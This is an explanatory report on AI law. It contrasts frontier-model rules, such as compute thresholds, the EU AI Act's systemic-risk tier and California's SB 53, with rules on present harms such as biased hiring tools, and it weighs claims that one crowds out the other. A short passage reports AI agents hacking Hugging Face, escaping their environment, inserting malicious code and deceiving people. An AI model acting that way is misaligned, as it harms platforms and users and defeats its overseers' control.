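# Frontier-Model Rules and Present-Harm Rules in AI Legislation

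## What are frontier rules and present-harm rules?

Since 2023, legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) has followed two lines. Frontier rules impose legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, mainly to prevent large-scale or catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help. Present-harm rules address harm that AI already does to individuals, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and deception of consumers. The European Union put both kinds into one law, Canada and South Korea tried to do the same, and American states have mostly written them as separate bills.

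Frontier rules apply to an AI model, the trained program itself, such as the one behind a chatbot. Present-harm rules apply to a system, which is a product that someone builds around a model for a purpose, such as sorting job applications. They also cover the system's use, so they apply to both the developer that builds it and the deployer that uses it on people. EU law calls the developer a "provider". It defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for private use, according to the wording reproduced in the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on deployers*. A company that builds a tool and uses it on its own staff is both a developer and a deployer.

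| | Frontier rules | Present-harm rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of the most capable models | Developers and deployers of systems used on people |
| Trigger | A property of the model, usually the computation used to train it; sometimes also the developer's revenue | The use: a "high-risk" area in EU law, a "consequential decision" about work, housing, credit and the like in US state laws |
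| Main duties | Test for dangerous capabilities, publish or file safety plans, report serious incidents, guard the model against theft | Check data for bias, keep records, provide human oversight, tell the people affected |
| Enforcer | The European Commission in the EU; the Attorney General in California | National market surveillance authorities in the EU; mostly attorneys general and civil rights agencies in US states |
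| Harm targeted | Mass casualties, major cyberattacks, loss of control over a model | Discrimination, privacy loss, consumer deception |

The case for a separate regime for the most capable models took shape in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined "frontier AI" models as highly capable foundation models (trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The twenty-four authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in circulation, and that the capabilities spread quickly. They therefore called for safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that regulators could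 see what was under development, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as a complement to present-harm rules, and they called for urgent action on the risks of current systems. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found that many later laws followed this arrangement, adding frontier rules on top of sector rules for housing or consumer protection. Anderljung and colleagues also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. As a starting point, they suggested identifying frontier models by the very large amount of computation used to train them, and legislators took up the suggestion.

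### Compute thresholds

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the total number of operations above which a rule applies. According to Caputo, this measure appeals to legislators because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, the chips and energy are scarce enough to track, and the burden falls on large companies rather than users.

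The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, classifies such a model as carrying "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model above the threshold has them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and may argue at that point that the model should not be classified this way. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. A much lower figure, 10^23, serves as a rough guide to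 whether a model is general-purpose at all.

American texts use a threshold of 10^26, ten times the EU figure. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, applied it to models and added a separate trigger for very large data centres. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies it to any foundation model and counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report on a new model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

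Whether a threshold is set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations greatly affects how many models it covers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, listed 33 publicly known models above 10^25 operations through mid-2025. It could estimate a figure for 25 of them, and only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. The figures are estimates because developers often do not disclose the numbers. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

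Both thresholds catch more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses a different method, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also finds that a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest existing model would catch a fairly steady number, about 15 models a year. The EU's threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, which it must do when technology requires. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had made no commitment to do so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

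Compute is also only a proxy for a model's ability. Better data, architectures and algorithms can make a model more capable without more training compute, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute as an initial filter to choose models for closer evaluation. A more capable model can even fall lower against a compute threshold than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that this happened with GPT-5 because OpenAI focused on post-training, the refinement stage after the main run. Caputo doubts that the EU's wording on cumulative training compute easily covers models that gain ability from "reasoning" at the time of use. SB 53 closes part of that gap by explicitly including compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not include compute used for answering.

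### A hiring tool under both kinds of rule

Suppose a retailer in Germany screens job applicants with a tool that reads CVs and ranks the candidates. A software company built the tool on a general-purpose model that a third company trained with 5×10^25 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The developer's model is at five times the EU's threshold and half the American one, so the developer has two sets of duties under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every general-purpose developer: technical documentation for the authorities, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. *Article 55* also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model and test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect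 the model against cyberattack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

In California the same developer has no obligations under SB 53, regardless of its revenue, because its model is not a frontier model. If it used more than another 5×10^25 operations to fine-tune the same model or train it with reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 and the statute would apply.

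The software company is the provider of a high-risk AI system. *Annex III* of the AI Act lists the sensitive areas, which include recruitment and tools that filter applications. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives a ranking tool like this one as an example, and notes that it could rank candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities lower, or exclude them. Software that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task. Neither is a program that helps applicants polish their own CVs, because it works outside the employer's process. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone, such as a recruiter making the final choice, does not take a tool out of the high-risk class.

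High-risk status means the software company must meet requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness, according to the Council of the EU's summary. The model developer keeps the obligations for the model, and the software company takes on those for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. However, a firm that retrains someone else's model with more than a third of the original compute becomes a provider of that model. In this example, the threshold is about 1.7×10^25 operations, far more than a maker of recruitment software would normally use.

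The retailer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the tool's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and keep logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the part the tool played in the decision, according to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator. A US or UK company assessing candidates based in the EU may come under the same rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

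The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment do not start until 2 December 2027, according to the annotated edition of *Article 26*. So in December 2026, the EU can fine the company that trained the model, but those duties do not yet apply to the tool maker or the retailer.

The American frontier statutes do not cover the tool maker or the employer. SB 53, the vetoed California bill SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act all address frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while SB 53 was still a bill. A job applicant in the United States depends on general anti-discrimination law, and on a present-harm statute where the state has one.

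### Where the line blurs

The EU's frontier tier can also cover present harms such as discrimination. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health, safety and security, and the European Commission lists risks to fundamental rights alongside loss of control over a model. A model that discriminated on a large scale, through thousands of products, could therefore fall within the definition. California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as help with a biological weapon. A model that disadvantaged a million applicants would not meet that definition.

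General-purpose models cause some of the harms that present-harm rules target. They reproduce bias from their training text and can repeat personal data from it. A model's bias also carries over into each product built on it, where neither the tool maker nor the employer can easily see it. The EU requires developers to tell downstream firms about a model's capabilities and limitations, and one of the stated purposes is to help those firms comply with their own obligations. This duty applies to developers far below the frontier, and it supports present-harm rules more than it protects against catastrophe. Present-harm rules can also cover large-scale dangers, since the list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity and water supply, where a failure could hurt a great many people at once.

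The word "present" has become contentious too. In 2025 Caputo wrote that even advocates of frontier regulation admitted the harms they feared had not yet occurred. But in July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This happened days before the Commission's new powers began, as Stan noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was citing agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people over the summer, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

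These incidents are present harms in the ordinary sense, but few would count under SB 53, California's frontier law. It requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in with modest losses is far below the catastrophic threshold. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, but only if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Type of harm distinguishes the two kinds of rules better than date does. Frontier rules concern what a very capable model might do at scale, and present-harm rules concern how people are treated when someone uses AI on them.

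### The laws in order of date

- June 2022: Canada's government introduces Bill C-27, containing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill dies in January 2025.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- May 2024: Colorado enacts SB 24-205 on algorithmic discrimination, and later repeals it before it takes effect.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, defers its high-risk duties.
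- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047. A year later, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records, he signs the milder SB 53, in force since January 2026.
- December 2024: South Korea's National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026.
- From May 2025: Members of Congress, and later the White House, pursue preemption, which would bar states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.
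- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

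## Why might one kind of rule displace the other, and what would prove it?

Crowding out here means that present-harm rules end up weaker or absent because lawmakers pursued frontier rules. The order in which these laws appeared does not settle whether that happened. Crowding out is hard to test because nobody can observe what Brussels or Sacramento would have done in 2024 had they ignored frontier models. Critics of frontier regulation still made the claim early, usually complaining that frontier models drew attention away from present harms.

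### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, replied with her co-authors in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement blames people and companies that already deploy automated systems, and asks for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against treating science fiction as science and called for attention to present problems.

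Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete over AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It adds that talk of AI doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about regulation while other communities have no say.

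Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this commentary into an explicit argument. They drew on the editorial, on remarks by Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, and on a blog post by David Thorstad. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk, by which they mean human extinction, has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
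- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds only if they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

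They accept that investment grew, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion, but they attribute the growth to ChatGPT, which would also explain why worry about extinction grew at the same time. That is plausible, though they test neither explanation. They reply to the point about executives that industry leaders also dominated policy debates on tobacco and energy, where they played risks down, and that academics and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But the list of signatories is weak evidence of whom legislators listen to. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

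Their case on corporate framing rests on two episodes. Google's chief executive said that biased and inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model were unacceptable. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. Neither episode shows what companies asked legislators to leave out of a bill.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the claim that attention to frontier models crowds out legislation on present harms. They cite the deepfake bills that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed, his veto of a bill on the largest models, and Executive Order 14110, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month their paper appeared. The revocation does not show that the frontier provisions hurt the others, but it does show that including a harm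 in an order does not ensure lasting protection against it. California's deepfake laws are narrow, and they do not show whether the legislature would have passed something broader had it spent no time on frontier models.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction can strengthen the case for regulating current systems. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning training data, while one worried about extinction might think the effort useless. But they conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation does not refute anything in the paper, but it is a reason to examine the choice of examples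 closely.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied to *Nature* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so governance has to deal with both near and distant risks. Price grants that limited time and money force choices. But his argument is about which risks deserve priority, while crowding out is a claim about cause and effect. His argument could be right even if frontier rules left a country without a discrimination law.

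The distraction argument is also about talk, but legislators can trade one kind of rule for the other without such talk. A senator who has never thought about extinction can still drop a bias audit to win votes for a frontier bill.

### Competition for the agenda

Political scientists have studied competition for attention for decades, although *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, notes that research on AI as an agenda issue is still limited. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes problems, proposals and politics as three largely separate streams. A law becomes possible when they meet in a "policy window", which soon closes, so advocates without a proposal ready miss it. This suggests that subjects compete for openings, but Kingdon also noticed spillover, in which an opening for one subject makes one for a similar subject more likely. ChatGPT's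 release in late 2022 could therefore have either helped or hindered present-harm rules.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes long periods in which specialists control an issue and little changes, broken by bursts of change when the issue reaches top leaders and the wider public. Specialised committees can work on many subjects at once, while a party leadership or a president can push only a few. On this view, a hearing on hiring software need not compete with one on biological weapons, but two AI bills awaiting a floor vote in the last week of a session might compete with each other.

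Jian-Hua Zhu made the starkest prediction in 1992, arguing that because the public agenda has limited room, one issue gains attention only at the expense of others. But the issue that loses attention need not be another AI issue. More coverage of AI and extinction might displace stories about taxes or hospitals and leave coverage of biased software unchanged.

### What experiments and counts have found

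Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated possible catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, in the second how likely it was within ten years and how significant it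 would be, and in the third all three.

Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second of these increases was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants in the third experiment also rated present harms well above catastrophe, both for AI's capability to cause them and for their likelihood.

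In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The results support that conclusion but do not rule out a small effect.

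These experiments measure public concern, not lawmaking. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas legislators were exposed to years of open letters and summits. Participants could also rate every risk as highly as they liked, but legislators must divide a fixed number of sitting days among the issues before them. Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the result does not establish what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

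For evidence about institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely on indicators that Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, collected in late 2023. Grunewald compared conditions before and after that spring's publicity about human extinction. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" had risen, and critics such as Gebru were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Executive Order 14110 had just addressed both kinds of harm. Britain's AI Safety Summit was the exception, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction.

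Grunewald called each strand weak on its own. The indicators show that attention and money for present harms did not collapse within about eight months, but the data end before most of the relevant laws were passed, amended or abandoned.

Counts of policy documents come closer to measuring lawmaking. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sorts 684 US federal documents on AI by the risks they mention. The documents come from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive, and had activity between January 2020 and January 2026. One document can count under several risks.

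| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

Discrimination appears less often than dangerous capabilities, but the two draw almost the same number of detailed proposals, and privacy draws more than either. Neither kind of concern has eliminated the other from federal AI legislation. However, the figures cannot show whether one is crowding out the other, because Hung and colleagues do not report a trend over time and count bills that died together with laws that passed. AGORA also leaves out most general statutes, so the figures miss older civil rights law.

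The classification is approximate. A language model did the sorting, and MIT, which runs the underlying project, warns that the model tends to mark documents as covering risks that they do not cover. In CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, an earlier pilot on more than 950 documents, the most common subjects included security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, which matter to both kinds of rule.

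State AI committees, by contrast, discuss present harms more than frontier risks. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the 18 published reports of these committees, which advise legislatures and governors. Unfair discrimination appears in 61% of the reports, and systems that perform worse for some groups appear in 50%. Only 16% mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discusses AI pursuing its own goals. California and New York enacted frontier laws anyway, so a committee's interest in a harm is a poor guide to what passes. A test of crowding out would need yearly counts, before and after 2023, that separate enacted rules from proposals, and none has been found so far.

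### Routes to displacement

Frontier rules could weaken present-harm rules in at least five ways, which depend on different people having to choose.

The simplest reason is limited agenda time. Legislatures work to deadlines, and a committee chair or party leader who takes up one AI bill may feel that AI has had enough attention. This explanation requires the same gatekeeper to control both bills. Displacement could run in either direction, since a long fight over hiring algorithms could also use up the time for a frontier bill.

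One kind of rule can also displace the other through concessions, but only if both are being negotiated together. A government might accept duties on model developers in return for a shorter list of high-risk uses, or a sponsor might drop a right to an explanation to keep industry from opposing the rest. In the EU, such exchanges would happen in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle a law's text. These trades are easier within a combined bill than across separate ones, though party leaders can still link two bills informally.

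Advocates also have limited money and staff. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the complaint that people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit students more effectively and place allies in influential posts, which draws funders and regulators away from current harms. It also reports that people worried about extinction sometimes dispute any imbalance. The complaint matters for legislation only if the resources would otherwise have gone to present-harm work. A donor who gives to prevent pandemics and extinction may never have considered funding a group that fights biased tenant screening.

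Even after both kinds of rule become law, one can displace the other if a single agency is responsible for both and has staff to enforce only one. This risk depends on who enforces what. The EU splits enforcement between the Commission and national authorities, so a shortage of inspectors in Brussels need not delay a complaint in Munich about a hiring tool. But the Commission writes guidelines for both kinds of rule, and a delay in those affects everyone. In an American state, the attorney general may be responsible for both kinds of law.

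Preemption bargains can do the most damage because they can remove existing rules. Congress could set a national standard for frontier developers and, in exchange for industry's support, bar states from enforcing their own AI laws, including laws on discrimination. States would then be unable to enforce their present-harm rules, even if no state had ever debated those rules together with frontier rules. The outcome would depend on the law's wording, since Congress could instead preempt only state frontier laws.

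### Routes to support

The same features can help present-harm rules. Publicity about catastrophe may open a policy window that advocates of discrimination law can use, as Kingdon's idea of spillover would predict. Brauner and Chan argued in an August 2023 TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Their argument gives people worried about extinction a reason to support present-harm rules. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies and share an interest in impact assessments, competitive pressure and weak accountability.

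A present-harm rule that lacks the votes to pass alone can pass in a bill that also contains frontier-model rules. But if opponents of the frontier-model rules defeat the bill, the protections for individuals fail too.

Documentation is a more technical kind of support. The EU, for example, requires model developers to inform the firms that build on their models. This works only if the information covers what those firms need. A report on biological weapons tests will not help a company find out whether its hiring tool favours men.

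### A common opponent

Both kinds of rule can also fail together, because the same people oppose them. Leach found that three ideas recurred in the Senate hearings: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American leadership requires light regulation. Senators adopted these ideas from industry witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that these ideas pushed present harms aside. None of the three depends on extinction risk, and opponents can use each one equally well against a safety test for a frontier model or a bias audit for hiring software.

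Industry witnesses did not all favour the same kind of rule. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is closer to present-harm rules than to frontier rules. Her position does not fit Nature's picture of an industry that profits from doomsday talk, though she may still have been asking for less regulation overall.

The state committee reports show the same tendency as the hearings. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports discuss benefits in more depth than risks across sectors, and that 19 of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report came from industry. For agriculture, the reports mention no risks.

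Events in 2025 offer a rough test of whether talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at that year's AI Action Summit in Paris, and welcomes the change because limited resources should go mostly to urgent risks. If such talk had been holding present-harm rules back, they should have advanced after the summit. But the EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado repealed its discrimination law. This fits the explanation that both kinds of rule face the same opponents better than it fits distraction. However, California and New York enacted frontier laws after the summit, so the evidence does not rule out lawmakers giving up present-harm rules in exchange for frontier rules.

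### Five tests for a particular case

If lawmakers weakened a present-harm rule before frontier rules reached the same agenda, frontier rules did not cause the change. The opposite order is only weak evidence of displacement, because after ChatGPT's release almost every AI bill changed while somebody was also discussing frontier models. Proving displacement also requires evidence that links the frontier rules to the weakening.

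The strongest evidence of crowding out is a documented trade, in which successive drafts, negotiating mandates or participants' accounts show that one side gave up a particular protection in return for a particular frontier provision, or for the removal of one. The record must show both what that side gave up and what it got. If a clause disappears from a draft in the same week that a frontier chapter appears, the timing suggests a trade but does not establish one. Participants' accounts also need caution, because negotiators have reasons to exaggerate what they won and to blame others for what they lost.

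The third test is whether the same people or groups had to split limited time and money between the two bills. A researcher can check whether the bills shared a sponsor, a committee, or a group that paid staff to work on both. If they shared none of these, competition for time and money is unlikely to explain why one displaced the other, though leaders could still have traded one for the other. The best evidence is an actual choice, such as a legislator shelving one bill to save the other or an agency moving its staff.

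We can't observe what would have happened without frontier rules, so the nearest substitute is a comparison with a place that had none. If a state that never considered a frontier bill also abandons its discrimination law under pressure from the same industry groups, frontier rules cannot have displaced the law there, and they become a weaker explanation elsewhere. But states are never fully independent cases, because they copy one another's bills, the same lobbyists work in many of them, and a federal threat of preemption affects them all at once. With so few laws to compare, one unusual case can also mislead.

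The last kind of evidence is the reasons decision-makers gave in veto messages, sponsors' statements and coalition letters. These are easy to find but not very reliable, since politicians choose reasons that sound respectable. Newsom's veto of the frontier bill, for example, is hard to interpret. He argued that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones, much as critics of frontier rules had, but he also cited the burden on California's companies. A reason is more credible when giving it works against the speaker's interests, as when a sponsor admits to having given up a protection.

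The same tests apply to the claim that frontier rules strengthened present-harm rules. A bias provision added to a bill at frontier advocates' request, or passed only with their allies' votes, would be evidence for that claim, just as a documented trade is evidence of displacement.

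## Did the EU weaken protections for people when it added general-purpose AI to the AI Act?

The same EU negotiators settled the frontier-model and present-harm rules in the same trilogues, so they could easily have traded one for the other. Between April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and December 2023, when Parliament and the member states agreed on it, the law gained a chapter on general-purpose models, governments won exceptions for the police, and companies won a way to take some systems off the high-risk list. The negotiating papers suggest that the police exceptions and the high-risk change had causes other than the new chapter. But no public record shows who gave up what in the final three days, so a bargain then remains possible.

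### How models entered a law about uses

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the Commission's proposal as mainly a way to harmonise the single market, which drew criticism from civil society groups and academics who wanted more attention to fundamental rights. The Commission built the proposal on product safety law, so the rules for a system depended on its purpose. A CV-screening tool counted as high-risk, while a language model with no set purpose did not. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that this effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose AI. They became responsible only if they significantly modified or adapted a system for a high-risk use.

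The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A new Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, had proposed that such systems meet every obligation of a high-risk system. The adopted text left the details to the Commission. It also exempted any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

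Parliament went further on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b covered foundation models whatever their eventual use and put the duties in the law itself. Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, said the aim was to cover the whole chain of companies from model to product. A developer would then have to deal with a problem such as language bias before it reached the products built on the model.

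The Spanish government chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and saw little conflict between the two articles. In its 28 November note, a preparatory paper for the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it wrote that both aimed to divide responsibility more fairly among the companies involved. The EU's first rules on models therefore had a purpose close to that of present-harm rules. The systemic-risk tier, the part that counts as a frontier rule, took shape only in autumn 2023.

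The two subjects developed side by side. Remote biometric identification, in the right-hand column, means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces from a street camera against a watch list.

| | General-purpose AI | Uses that affect people |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Almost no duties for the original developer | Every listed system is high-risk; ban on live biometric identification by police, with exceptions |
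| Council, December 2022 | Duties for general-purpose systems, details left to the Commission | Listed systems escape if their output is "purely accessory" to a decision; wider police exceptions; national security exemption |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Duties for all foundation models | Listed systems escape if they pose no significant risk; ban on live biometric identification without exceptions; several new bans |
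| Deal, December 2023 | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk | Developers assess for themselves whether a listed system escapes; police exceptions with safeguards; more bans than in 2021 |

### The three-country paper and the final duties

On 24 October 2023, negotiators backed a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Within a month, France, Germany and Italy objected in an informal position paper. The three governments wanted codes of conduct and, at first, no penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models and called the proposed norms untested. They argued that risk lies in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology, according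 to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

That argument resembles the case for present-harm rules, which also starts from how AI is used. But France and Germany were not asking for stronger rules on uses either. According to *Council to vote on EU AI Act*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, both countries raised objections on behalf of their law enforcement agencies, and France wanted very little oversight of AI in policing and migration control. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the talks, linked the French and German position on models to two domestic companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. A co-founder of Mistral was a former state secretary with direct access to President Macron.

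On 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Spanish presidency circulated a compromise the next day, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 December. They kept the codes as an addition to binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*. The final law applies the duties on documentation, copyright and training content to every general-purpose developer. Its duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity apply only to models with systemic risk.

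The Council of the EU draft of 28 November required every developer to evaluate its model, while the final law requires this only of developers in the upper tier. This is a loss for people affected by AI, because a bias test on a mid-sized model would help every company that builds on it. However, the final law lowered the draft's compute threshold for the upper tier from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which brings in more models.

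The draft also defined systemic risk by its effects on the economy and society, including national security, public policy and public health. The final definition adds fundamental rights, which lets the frontier tier cover discrimination. It is unclear which side asked for this addition. The draft chapter also required developers to make AI-generated images, audio, video and text detectable as artificial. The final Act keeps this protection against deception in its separate article on transparency.

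### Present-harm researchers asked for rules on models

In March 2023, Gebru responded to the pause letter by asking for regulation of harm companies were already causing. A few weeks later, she and her co-authors asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, released their brief, and Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reported 57 further signatories.

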